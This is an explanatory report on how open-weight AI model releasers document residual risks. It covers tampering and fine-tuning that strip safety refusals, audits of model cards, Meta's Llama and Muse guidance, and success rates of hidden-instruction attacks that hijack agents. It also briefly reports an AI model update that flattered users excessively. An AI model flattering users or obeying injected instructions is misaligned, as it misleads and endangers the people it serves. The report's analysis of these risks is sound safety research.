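# How open-weight AI models disclose their remaining risks and removable safeguards

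## Open weights, model documentation and removable safeguards

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer adjusts the weights using many examples until the outputs serve the intended objective, so the weights hold what the model has learned. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface (an API), or publish them as a file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and the organisation that publishes them is called the releaser. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples of open-weight models. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation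 Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that most open releases include the weights but neither the training code nor the training data.

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described the effects of publishing a model's weights. People can adapt the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further) on text in a language the developer neglected, which takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send its data to the developer. However, the developer can no longer control the users or see what they do. The benefits are not seriously disputed. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, credits open weights with more transparency,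 wider testing by outsiders and a less concentrated market.

Some people who download a model are deployers, who put it into a product or service. Others publish a modified version, called a derivative model, which someone else may modify again. The model's use can also harm third parties, who never chose to use it, such as the target of a fraud or a person whose face appears in a fabricated image.

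### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which it cannot roll back in this way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and puts the model's downloads at over 3 million a month. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better model, but the copies already downloaded would still have had the fault.

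Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, a public repository for models, can take weights down, but anyone who already has a copy can still share it. Some releases also bypass these platforms. According to NTIA, the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in the sense that nobody can guarantee the model's removal, but its spread can still be slowed. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads has some effect, and that a releaser can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Legal demands are more useful against large models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres with an identifiable operator, whereas a small model can run on a machine that nobody else knows about.

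A releaser can correct a model's documentation at any time but cannot change the copies of the model already released, and the people using those copies may not see the correction. Chae and colleagues treat it as normal in open release for documentation to be lost or become outdated as models pass between users.

### Two kinds of safeguard

An external safeguard is a filter or monitor that runs beside the model and is not part of its weights. It might check each request before the model receives it, or each answer before the user sees it. The provider of a closed model controls the filter, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Developers who release open-weight models still have reason to publish filters, because deployers can build them into products and the UK AI Security Institute considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

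Safety tuning is training that makes a model refuse or soften its answers to harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so a user cannot leave it out when running the model, but further training can undo it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this laborious. Tampering is any change to a released model that weakens its safeguards or adds a harmful capability. Tamper resistance is the amount of tampering effort needed to make the model harmful to a stated degree. Because it is a quantity, the labels "safe" and "unsafe" do not describe it properly.

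People have already published thousands of derivatives with the safeguards deliberately trained away. Casper and colleagues also cite experiments in which fine-tuning with no harmful purpose brought out harmful behaviour. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer correspondence may therefore weaken the model's refusals without intending to, and will not find out unless it tests the model again.

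A third, earlier measure is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, which leaves less for someone tampering with the model to uncover. The UK AI Security Institute considers this one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, but says developers have published little about how they filter or how well it works.

Users also get round the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded requests and sometimes by fine-tuning through an API. However, the provider of a closed model can watch for such attempts, repair the weakness and close an account, while whoever releases an open-weight model can do none of these things.

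### Documents that inform, forbid or bind

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model, describing its intended uses, limits and test results for different groups of people. They were concerned about biased systems, such as face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women, and modelled the section on unsuitable uses after the warning labels on food and toys.

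The model card has since become the standard document for an open release, and is often much longer now. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying releases by how much of the work they make public, recommends that a card cover intended uses, evaluation, risks and mitigations. Many releasers add a technical report, a longer account of how they built and tested the model, mainly for researchers. Some also publish a responsible-use guide, which advises deployers on what tests to run and what safeguards to add. Releasers use these documents to inform and, in the guide, to advise, but they do not forbid anything in them.

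A releaser can list the uses it does not allow in an acceptable use policy, but it needs a licence to bind users legally. The licence is the legal grant under which others may use, change and redistribute the model. Chae and colleagues distinguish these normative and legal functions from an informational one, and argue that grouping all three as "transparency" hides how little the informational and normative functions can enforce.

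Their legal argument is that an acceptable use policy binds a user only if the user has agreed to it, or if the law treats them as having agreed, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Many releasers also choose a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights for any purpose. A separate list of forbidden uses then contradicts the licence, and the licence often prevails. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, carry Apache 2.0, while their usage policy is on a website and the model cards do not mention it. Meta avoids this conflict by writing its policy for Llama into the licence.

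Even a well-drafted licence can be hard to enforce. No court has settled whether copyright covers model weights, and an organisation that cannot see how people use the model it released will seldom detect a breach. Licence restrictions therefore mostly affect identifiable companies with legal departments, and do little to deter people who intend to commit crimes.

### Who reads a disclosure

Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to have many kinds of reader, including software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy. Readers of an open-weight model's card want rather different things.

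A deployer has to decide whether to use the model, which external safeguards to add, and what to retest after fine-tuning. General warnings help little with these decisions. The developer of a derivative model needs to know which safeguards further training is likely to damage, and must choose whether to pass the warnings on to whoever uses the derivative model.

A hosting platform can act on many models at once. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms could make downloaders acknowledge the safety disclosures, give well-documented models more visibility, and delist models that people repeatedly misuse. To do this, a platform would need disclosures it can compare across releasers. Policymakers also need comparable disclosures, for example to decide whether a class of release calls for rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers currently have limited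 access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems and how well the safeguards work.

Attackers can read model documentation too. They learn almost nothing from a bare statement that safeguards can be removed, but a detailed comparison of models might help them choose one.

Finally, the third party has the most at stake and is the least likely to read the documentation. Someone defrauded with a modified model usually cannot tell which model was used, let alone find its model card. Casper and colleagues add that the long supply chains of open-weight models, with several rounds of modification in several jurisdictions, make it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm.

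### Residual risk and the ladder of four statements

In risk management, residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards institute, adopts this definition and gives two reasons for documenting residual risk: the provider has to think its risks through, and users learn what may happen to them.

The definition is ambiguous for an open-weight model because people who receive the model can reverse the treatment. In a hypothetical example, a model complies with 2 of 100 harmful requests as released, and with 90 of 100 after someone spends a day training it further. The first rate applies to a deployer who leaves the model unchanged, while the second applies to third parties who could be harmed by someone who retrains it. A report that gives only the first rate is accurate but leaves out most of what is specific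 to open weights. The second rate still measures only compliance, so it indicates little about harm until someone checks the quality of the answers.

A releaser can therefore make four quite different statements about what remains, in ascending order of what it must find out first.

1. *The model has flaws.* It may produce false, biased or harmful output. This flaw statement is true of every model, closed ones included, and costs the releaser a sentence. Chae and colleagues object to phrases such as "may generate harmful content" because they come without the tests behind them or the conditions under which safety degrades.
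2. *Users can remove the safeguards.* This removability statement concerns open weights in particular. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains one, a warning that malicious parties could enhance the model's harmful capabilities. Since it holds for every open-weight model, it gives a deployer no ground for preferring one to another.
3. *Removal costs this much.* A cost statement puts a figure on tamper resistance in time, money or data. Casper and colleagues think that even defences which survive thousands of steps of further training might fall in minutes and for tens of dollars. To make such a statement about its own model, a releaser has to attack it.
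4. *The modified model can do this much.* A capability statement rests on a worst-case estimate, a measurement of what the model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. OpenAI's researchers published one for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The method is unsettled: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, calls it unclear how to make such estimates rigorously.

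The effort needed to remove a model's safeguards varies independently of the model's capability, so a measure of one can't replace a measure of the other. A small model may lose its refusals within minutes and still provide no dangerous information. Removing the refusals of a very capable model may take weeks, but the resulting model may then be of real help to a criminal.

A capability statement also needs a baseline for comparison. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible, and a releaser may fairly point out that an equally capable model is already in circulation. NTIA adopted marginal risk as its own standard, but warned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute one more.

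A disclosure's purpose depends on who can act on it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a risk. A disclosure can help mitigate a risk when a deployer learns of a weakness and works around it. The same wording may also serve to transfer the risk, when the releaser leaves the model unchanged and the deployer now counts as forewarned.

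There is a reasonable argument for leaving part of the work to deployers. They know the setting, while developers, as NIST observes, often have no information about how people may use a system. But this argument applies poorly to the statement that safeguards can be removed. A deployer can guard its own product and retest after its own fine-tuning, but it cannot influence what strangers do with other copies of the weights. A stranger may use those copies to harm a third party, and probably neither has read the model card. The releaser chose to publish the weights, a decision it could not reverse afterwards. So for each release one has to ask how far up the ladder the releaser went, and whether what it wrote there helps a deployer act on the risk or mainly gives grounds for blaming the deployer later.

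## What published model cards contain: two audits

Two groups have checked model documentation in bulk. Chae and colleagues searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, as of 11 January 2026, for words related to safety. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of a much smaller set of prominent models and recorded which safeguards the developers described. Neither group graded individual documents for quality, so their figures need careful interpretation. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they make public, helps answer some questions the audits leave open.

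### Cards, licences and policies

Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) have a model card of some kind, 425 (85.0%) have an explicit licence, 376 (75.2%) have "safety-specific fields" and 106 (21.2%) have an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues do not define a safety-specific field, so the 75.2% could include anything from a section of test results to a one-line caution. They report that safety information is often in a general README file, without its own heading.

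The share of models with an acceptable use policy depends on whether Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models is counted. Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 96 of the 500 models in the sample (19.2%), so including them would raise the share from 21.2% to about 40%. Leaving them out seems right if the question is what a person downloading the model will see, but it understates how many models are covered by a policy. Because these are percentages of models, one company with many models can change them substantially, and the percentages of developers could be quite different.

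### What a keyword can show

The safety keywords come from a profile of generative AI risks that NIST published in 2024. Chae and colleagues drew up a word list for each of its 12 risk categories and counted a model under a category if its documentation contained at least one word from the list. Information security had the most models, with 288, followed by CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) with 256 and harmful bias with 183.

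The word lists make it hard to believe the apparent result that more than half of the most popular open-weight models come with some discussion of weapons of mass destruction. The CBRN list includes every word beginning with "capabilit", and the information security list includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that advertises a model's coding capabilities therefore counts under both headings, which probably explains some of their lead. Similarly, "environment" counts as a reference to environmental impact, although in a model card it often means a software environment.

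Keyword counts also cannot separate a test result from an admission that nobody ran the test, since both may contain the word "bias". None of the lists has a term for fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards. If a developer described how quickly fine-tuning removes its model's safeguards, the count would include that description only if it also used a listed word. The counts are at best a rough measure of how much a developer writes about risk in general, and they give almost no information about the risks specific to open weights.

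### Developers' habits and download counts

Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and its total number of governance-related keywords, even though more deployers depend on popular models and more people would complain about gaps in their documentation. They fitted several kinds of curve, and R² was below 0.01 for all of them, meaning that downloads account for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral, and the gpt-oss models, appear among both the sparsely and the extensively documented ones.

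The developer's identity is much more informative. Documentation from Meta and Google tends to contain many of the keywords, while Qwen's tends to contain few. Chae and colleagues also converted the text of each card into a list of numbers representing its content, and found that cards from the same developer formed clusters. Some of this clustering is expected, because companies often reuse text across a family of models.

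The word lists are crude, and errors in the counts would weaken any measured association with popularity, so the true association may be somewhat stronger than the R² suggests. But the same counts reveal differences between developers, which makes it less likely that errors are hiding a large popularity effect. The sample contains only heavily downloaded models, so it provides little evidence about the many obscure derivatives. The results also don't show whether writing a fuller card would bring a particular model more downloads.

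Chae and colleagues conclude that demand does not drive this kind of documentation and that it depends largely on developers' arbitrary choices. That makes it hard to excuse a thin card as a result of the market or the technology, since others releasing models in the same market write more.

### Warnings without test results

Chae and colleagues find that many safety sections contain only a statement that the model has flaws, without describing the tests behind it or the failures they found. A deployer cannot reproduce such a claim or plan around it. A warning such as "may generate harmful content" doesn't show whether the model still refuses when a user presents a request as role-play or approaches a forbidden subject gradually over several turns. Suppose a card listed 95% refusal of direct requests for self-harm methods but only 60% after ten turns of conversation. A company building a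 homework assistant could respond by limiting the length of conversations or adding a filter, but the general warning gives it no basis for choosing such measures. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card on which developers would report observed behaviour in such cases.

They also object that cards rarely disclose in any standard way which other models influenced a new one, for instance by generating its training examples or judging its answers. A deployer then cannot tell whether the model's refusals come from its developer's own safety work or were learned from another company's system, whose weaknesses the model may also have inherited.

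Chae and colleagues describe these faults as frequent but do not count them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides some numbers. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. When releasing their models, twelve of the companies published results on capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published results on risks. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

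Five of the 13 flagship models had open weights. Their scores on the three groups of indicators closest to residual risk were as follows.

| Company and model | Risks | Model mitigations | Downstream mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

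The "risks" group covers whether a company lists the risks it considered, publishes test results that others can reproduce, and names outside evaluators. "Model mitigations" mainly concerns safety tuning and how well it works, while "downstream mitigations" includes tools and guidance for people who build on the model. The five open releasers average 40% on risks, compared with 27.5% for the eight closed developers. The open group leads only because of IBM. Without it, the open average falls to 25%, so publishing weights apparently does not lead a company to publish its risk assessments.

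Meta scored 80% for what it offers downstream developers and zero for disclosing its own mitigations. The zero is a little harsh, since one of the five indicators covers preventing theft of model weights, which is a poor fit for a company that releases them publicly. The other four concern safety tuning and are fair. One would expect these scores from a company that leaves much of the safety work to deployers without showing them how much remains.

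Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet for Llama 4, gives Meta a point for listing the risks it had considered, which include chemical and biological weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. It gives no point for evaluating them. Meta states that it assesses residual risk before its leadership approves a release, and it published the conclusion that Llama 4 does not introduce risk that could plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. The scorers found no published results from that assessment, so deployers have to take the conclusion on trust.

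The Index scored OpenAI on o3, Google on Gemini 2.5 and Mistral on Medium 3, all closed models, so its results do not cover gpt-oss, Gemma or Mistral's open releases. Scores also depend partly on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta submitted their own reports, while the Index team compiled those for Alibaba and DeepSeek from public material. The average score rose by almost 10 points after companies responded to their initial scores. Some of the information that earned points may therefore be in a company's answers to the Index but not in the model card that a deployer reads.

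None of the 100 indicators concerns tampering. The closest one awards a point for publishing risk results from before and after safety tuning. The Index gives an invented example in which attempts to obtain misinformation succeed 80% of the time before safety tuning and 2% afterwards. For an open-weight model, the "before" figure is arguably more important because it gives a rough idea of what users would get back by undoing the safety tuning. It probably underestimates the worst case, since an adversary could then add capabilities. Of the five open releasers, only IBM earned the point.

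### Reporting on tampering

Casper and colleagues looked for tampering directly. They took the most-downloaded model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads, counting only organisations that had released a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model) in 2025. They used download statistics from 15 October 2025. Taking one model per organisation prevents a prolific company such as Alibaba from dominating the results. No Llama or Mistral model is among the ten.

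The audit also covered a set of image and video generators that earlier research had identified as common tools for making deepfakes. The paper's text puts the number at five, but its results table has six, with Stable Video Diffusion as the extra one. The discrepancy hardly matters because that model's documentation covers none of the safeguards in question.

For each model, the researchers recorded how much was reported about five safeguards: curation of training data for safety, training meant to resist tampering, tests of the model under tampering, staged release, and methods for tracing a model's origin and later modifications. The four levels of reporting were no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, and a dedicated section or paper. Data curation was the only safeguard with much reporting.

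| Reporting on safety-related data curation | Language models | Image and video models |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated section | Granite-3.3 | none |
| Paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Phi-4 | none |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3, Gemma 3 | FLUX, Wan2.x |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B, GLM-4.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo, LTX-Video |

Six of the ten language models and two of the image and video models thus have at least a sentence on the subject. These counts may make the developers look better than they should. Casper and colleagues note that some of the paragraph-length descriptions concern safety tuning late in training, not the filtering of initial training data that may be key to resisting tampering.

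In the other four categories, the only positive result was OpenAI's report of tampering tests for gpt-oss, published in a dedicated paper. No developer reported tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance methods for any of the 16 models. Across all five categories, 71 of the 80 entries are "no mention".

### How to read "no mention"

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not imply that a developer did nothing, and that their table is not a scorecard. They suggest that developers may not be using the techniques, may be using them without reporting it, or may lack methods that work well enough. The last explanation seems quite likely for tamper-resistant training, where independent testers have so far undone even purpose-built defences within several hundred steps of further training. It is less convincing for missing tampering tests. Testing methods are immature and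 hard to compare, but a developer that can train a frontier model can also fine-tune it and check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

The scale has other weaknesses. It measures length, but two sentences that include a figure may be more useful to a deployer than a page of principles. The researchers also excluded external safeguards that accompany a model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, though a deployer might well find these more useful than anything in the model card.

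The caveat about "no mention" matters most for judging how careful a developer was, and much less for disclosure. A developer that ran tampering tests and kept the results to itself knows something about how hard the safeguards are to remove and what the model could do without them, while a developer that ran none knows neither. In both cases, the deployer and the third party learn nothing about this from the documentation. Withholding a known danger usually deserves more blame than failing to look for one, though a developer could use that as a reason not to look.

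Three models, Granite 3.3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, appear both in the Index and among the ten language models that Casper and colleagues examined. IBM, which makes Granite, scored 95 out of 100, the highest total in the Index's history, and earned every available point on risks. Yet Casper and colleagues recorded "no mention" of tampering tests for Granite. A developer can apparently meet a demanding general standard of transparency without reporting how its model behaves after someone modifies it.

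Neither audit shows how many releasers warn that users can remove the safeguards. Chae and colleagues had no keyword for such a warning, and Casper and colleagues recorded techniques and tests, so they would not have counted a warning alone. Both samples also predate Inkling, an open-weight model released in 2026. The finding that one developer in ten reported tampering tests applies to October 2025.

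## Llama: guidance that assigns safety work to developers

Meta scored 80% in the Transparency Index for helping people who build on its models and zero for disclosing its own mitigations. These scores fit a division of labour that Meta set out in 2023, in which it gives a general-purpose model a standard level of safety and deployers, whom it calls developers, make their own products safe. Much of Llama's safety documentation is therefore advice to deployers on making their products safe.

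### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), which accompanied Llama 2, takes developers through four stages: choosing a use, fine-tuning the model for it, filtering what users type and what the model answers, and giving users a way to report problems. Meta makes developers responsible for assessing the risks of their chosen use and for applying best practices to make it safe. For filters, the guide refers them mostly to outside resources, such as Microsoft's Azure content filters and a public list of offensive words.

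The guide presents fine-tuning as a way to add safety. Meta warns that fine-tuning can introduce bias, privacy and security problems, but not that it can weaken the refusals Meta trained into the model. Developers who follow the advice to run safety benchmarks on the fine-tuned model would probably notice such a loss, though they would have no reason to expect it. In a passage on user input, Meta acknowledges that safeguards trained into the model "may be subverted", but it is referring to cleverly worded requests from users of a finished product, not to retraining the weights.

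In the Llama 2 card, which Mintlify's *Model Details* reproduces, Meta states that its testing was in English, that no testing could cover every scenario, and that nobody can predict the model's outputs. Meta asks developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before deployment. The card also includes a table of results on safety datasets.

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), the edition for Llama 3.1, kept most of the 2023 text, including the account of fine-tuning. By then Meta had its own filters to offer, and it presented the developer's share of the work as a benefit rather than a duty, although the work was much the same. In 2023 Meta had written that developers using open models would "need to ensure that their products are safe". The 2024 version of that sentence says they have "more power to ensure that their products are safe".

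The 2024 guide is more useful on languages, where it gives deployers advice they can act on rather than a general warning about harmful content. Llama 3.1 supports eight languages. Meta warns that a model may produce text in other languages, and so appear to support them, even though nobody has properly tested its safety in those languages. It suggests adding a filter to block them.

### The Llama 4 card and its companion filters

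NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025) reproduces the model card that Meta published with Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in April 2025. In it, Meta writes that large language models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that developers should build them into a system with additional guardrails. Meta supplies three tools for this. Llama Guard checks users' requests and the model's answers for harmful content, Prompt Guard looks for attempts to manipulate the model through its input, and Code Shield catches insecure code in the model's output.

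All three are external safeguards, so a person who downloads Llama 4 in order to misuse it can leave them out.

Meta tested Llama models in common uses, such as chatbots, with Llama Guard 3 filtering both requests and answers. This setup makes sense if deployers follow Meta's advice, because it resembles what their users will encounter. But a deployer who leaves the filter out cannot tell how much of the safety came from the filter and how much from the model. Meta also tested for weaknesses tied to particular capabilities, including long inputs, multiple languages and coding. The model card gives no safety results from either set of tests.

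Meta's reported evaluations cover only the 16-bit weights. Many deployers will prefer a compressed version, which stores each number less precisely to save memory. Meta publishes a compressed version of Maverick and provides code that compresses Scout to fit on a single high-end graphics processor. Meta says this code causes little loss of performance, but the model card has no evidence on whether compression preserves refusals equally well.

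Meta is more exact about where its support ends. Llama 4 supports 12 languages, although its training data included 200. Developers may fine-tune it for other languages if they comply with the licence and the acceptable use policy, and are then responsible for using it safely in them. Meta tested image understanding with up to five input images. Developers who want to use more must mitigate the risks themselves and do additional testing and tuning. Deployers can see from these limits where Meta's testing stopped, but not how the model behaves beyond that point.

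### Three critical risk areas without results

Meta identifies three areas of critical risk in the card, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. It used tests designed by experts to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out an attack, but the tests it describes cover only chemical and biological weapons. It also ran red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour, to look for breaches of its content policies.

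For child safety, Meta filtered its initial training data. A team of experts then assessed whether the trained model could produce dangerous output, and Meta used their findings for further tuning and red teaming. Meta also extended its benchmarks to cover multi-image and multilingual prompts.

The third area is cyberattacks. Meta identified the capabilities an attacker would need, then tested Llama 4 and comparable models for them. The challenges covered automating attacks, finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities, and automating harmful workflows.

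The Llama 4 card describes the testing programme reasonably well but gives no scores, failure rates or conclusions for any of the three areas. The Index's scorers found that Meta had elsewhere published a reassuring conclusion about catastrophic cyberattacks, also without the results behind it. The Llama 4 card is less informative in this respect than the Llama 2 card, which included some safety figures.

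### Nothing on modified models

None of the tests described in the Llama 4 card covers a modified model, and neither the card nor the two guides indicate how easily further training undoes the safety tuning. The closest statement in the card is that Llama 4 gives researchers a resource for "studying the robustness of safety fine-tuning". Meta evidently knew that this was an active research question, but it reports no findings of its own.

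Meta explained a similar omission in its assessment of Code World Model, another of its open-weight models. It left out further training by an attacker because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. The assumption is weak because a single expert can publish a further-trained model for anyone to download.

Of the four statements, the Llama 2 and Llama 4 cards make only the most basic one, that the models have flaws and that Meta cannot predict their outputs. In its 2023 and 2024 guides, Meta comes a little closer to a removability statement by acknowledging that users may subvert safeguards, but it is referring to subversion through prompts. The guides also contain no cost or capability statement.

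### A health chatbot in Swahili

Suppose a firm with six employees wants to offer a health chatbot in Swahili, which is not one of Llama 4's supported languages. It plans to fine-tune Scout on health conversations, let patients send photographs, and run a compressed version to save money. The table shows how much the Llama 4 model card helps.

| Part of the plan | Meta's instruction | What the firm can predict | What it has to find out |
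|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Make sure that use in other languages is safe and responsible | The model will probably answer in Swahili | Whether its advice is sound and its refusals hold in Swahili |
| Filters | Deploy tools such as Llama Guard | Which kinds of problem each tool addresses | Whether Llama Guard recognises dangerous medical content in Swahili |
| Photographs | Mitigate, test and tune for more than five images | Meta tested image understanding up to that limit | What happens when a patient sends eight |
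| Fine-tuning | Test and tune for the application | Nothing about the effect on refusals | Whether the training weakened them |
| Compressed version | No safety instruction | A small loss of performance, according to Meta | Whether it is as safe as the 16-bit version |

The firm would not get a refusal rate or an error rate for medical questions, even in English. In a statement on its safety policies, Meta says that its red team explored risks including medical advice for Llama 2, and that the team's attempts to get around the safeguards included prompts in other languages. A few results from similar tests of Llama 4 would have given the firm a starting point.

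Some of the advice also fits this firm badly. The 2024 guide recommends a language filter that would shut out the firm's customers. The Llama 4 card includes a sample system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The sample forbids phrases such as "it's important to" because they sound preachy, but a health service may well need to tell a patient that it's important to see a doctor. Meta offers the prompt only as a template, so the firm can change it if someone notices the problem.

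The firm needs Swahili-speaking clinicians to write test questions and judge the answers before it can fill the last column of the table, and it has to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model. If it skips this work, faults may go unnoticed until its patients encounter them.

### Who is equipped to do the work

Meta leaves so much to deployers mainly because the right safeguards depend on the product. The 2024 guide gives the example of a question about how a Ponzi scheme works. Refusing to answer is the most cautious response and explaining fully is the most helpful, and Meta wants developers to choose the balance for their own audience. A bank training its fraud investigators would presumably want the explanation. Meta also says it builds its own products this way. Its *Building Generative AI Responsibly* (2023) describes safeguards for a specific use at every layer, from model training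 to interactions with users.

Meta gives another reason in its 2023 guide, arguing that a model trained on heavily filtered data may later fail to recognise unsafe content and handle it properly. This may be true for a deployer who adds good safeguards of its own, but it fits poorly with the UK AI Security Institute's view that filtering training data is one of the most important protections for open-weight models.

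One objection to this guidance is that it assigns safety work to those least equipped to do it. In its 2023 guide, Meta lists small businesses among those who benefit from open release, since they cannot afford to train a large model themselves. It suggests that developers consider having trained annotators rank the model's answers, assembling diverse red teams, bringing in subject-matter experts, and building classifiers to screen the output. Meta acknowledges that human labelling can be expensive and that classifiers are harder to develop than simple lists of banned words. Meta can afford all this for its own products, but a six-person firm probably can't.

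Meta can fairly say that its safety tuning and free filters save a small firm a great deal of work, and that the firm would be worse off without them. But the argument from context applies to only part of the work Meta leaves to developers. Only the firm can decide how its chatbot should respond to a frightened patient. But every deployer faces largely the same questions about how quickly ordinary fine-tuning erodes Llama 4's refusals and whether compression erodes them too, and Meta could answer those questions once for all of them.

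### What changed with Muse Glimmer

After Llama 4, Meta turned towards closed models. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the release of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 as a partial return to openness. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a well-equipped home computer. Meta designed it as an agent, a model that uses other software to carry out multi-step tasks.

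Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for the compressed versions, repeats the Llama 4 position almost unchanged. Meta strongly recommends deploying the model within a larger system with additional guardrails, but no longer names filters such as Llama Guard. It reports testing Glimmer with "those safeguards", but the card never identifies them, so a deployer cannot reproduce the tested setup. Meta still lists Llama's filters, as "Llama Protections", on the same site as Glimmer, in the menu on its *Muse Spark 1.3* page, but a deployer who reads only the card would not learn of them.

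Meta also released Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't include the acceptable use policy that was part of Llama's licence. Glimmer's model card mentions a separate usage policy, but the only uses the card lists as out of scope are audio, which the model doesn't support, and those that break the law or the Apache terms. Meta therefore has much less legal control over Glimmer's deployers than it had over Llama's.

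In return, deployers get more figures. In a test of attacks that try to hijack an agent through instructions hidden in material it reads, 28.4% succeeded against Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6. On a privacy test, Glimmer's violation rate was 26.4%, between Gemma's 12.1% and Qwen's 53.4%. Deployers can use these figures to choose between models, and the figures support Meta's advice to have a person confirm any action the agent cannot reverse.

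Meta also published scores on six tests of chemical and biological knowledge and laboratory skills. Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, on all six, and Meta concludes that the release is unlikely to make new threats possible. This is an argument from marginal risk, so the size of the gap matters. Glimmer trails Kimi K3 by 11 percentage points on one test but by only 1.7 on another, about laboratory protocols. The comparison with Gemma and Qwen is probably more relevant, because those models, like Glimmer, are small enough to run on a private machine. Glimmer beats both on two of the six tests, so its release may add slightly to the capabilities already available, though hardly enough to overturn Meta's conclusion.

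Meta rates Glimmer's risk as "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It inferred the last two ratings from the original Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings and is generally stronger than Glimmer.

The card does not specify which version of Glimmer produced the chemical and biological scores. Scores from a version without safety mitigations would roughly indicate what an attacker could recover by removing Glimmer's refusals, though not what further training could add. According to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its assessments of frontier models typically use such a version, but Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of frontier AI.

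Deployers remain responsible for much the same things, with some additions for agents and children. Meta asks them to test the languages they intend to use, and makes them responsible for assessing and mitigating the risks if people under 18 may use their system. The card is less helpful on languages than its predecessor, because Meta warns that performance may degrade outside a "strongly supported set" but doesn't list the languages in it. The firm in the Swahili example could not tell whether it was working beyond Meta's support.

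The card still contains no test of a modified model and no statement that users can remove the safeguards, although Meta offers the full-precision weights specifically for fine-tuning. Glimmer's documentation therefore remains on the lowest rung. The comparative scores would form part of a capability statement, but they are not a worst-case estimate.

On 15 October 2026 Meta released a far larger open-weight model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta writes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it therefore gave the model additional safety tuning. This helps deployers who leave the model unchanged, but it does little to stop an attacker unless the tuning is also harder to undo, and Meta does not claim that in the announcement.

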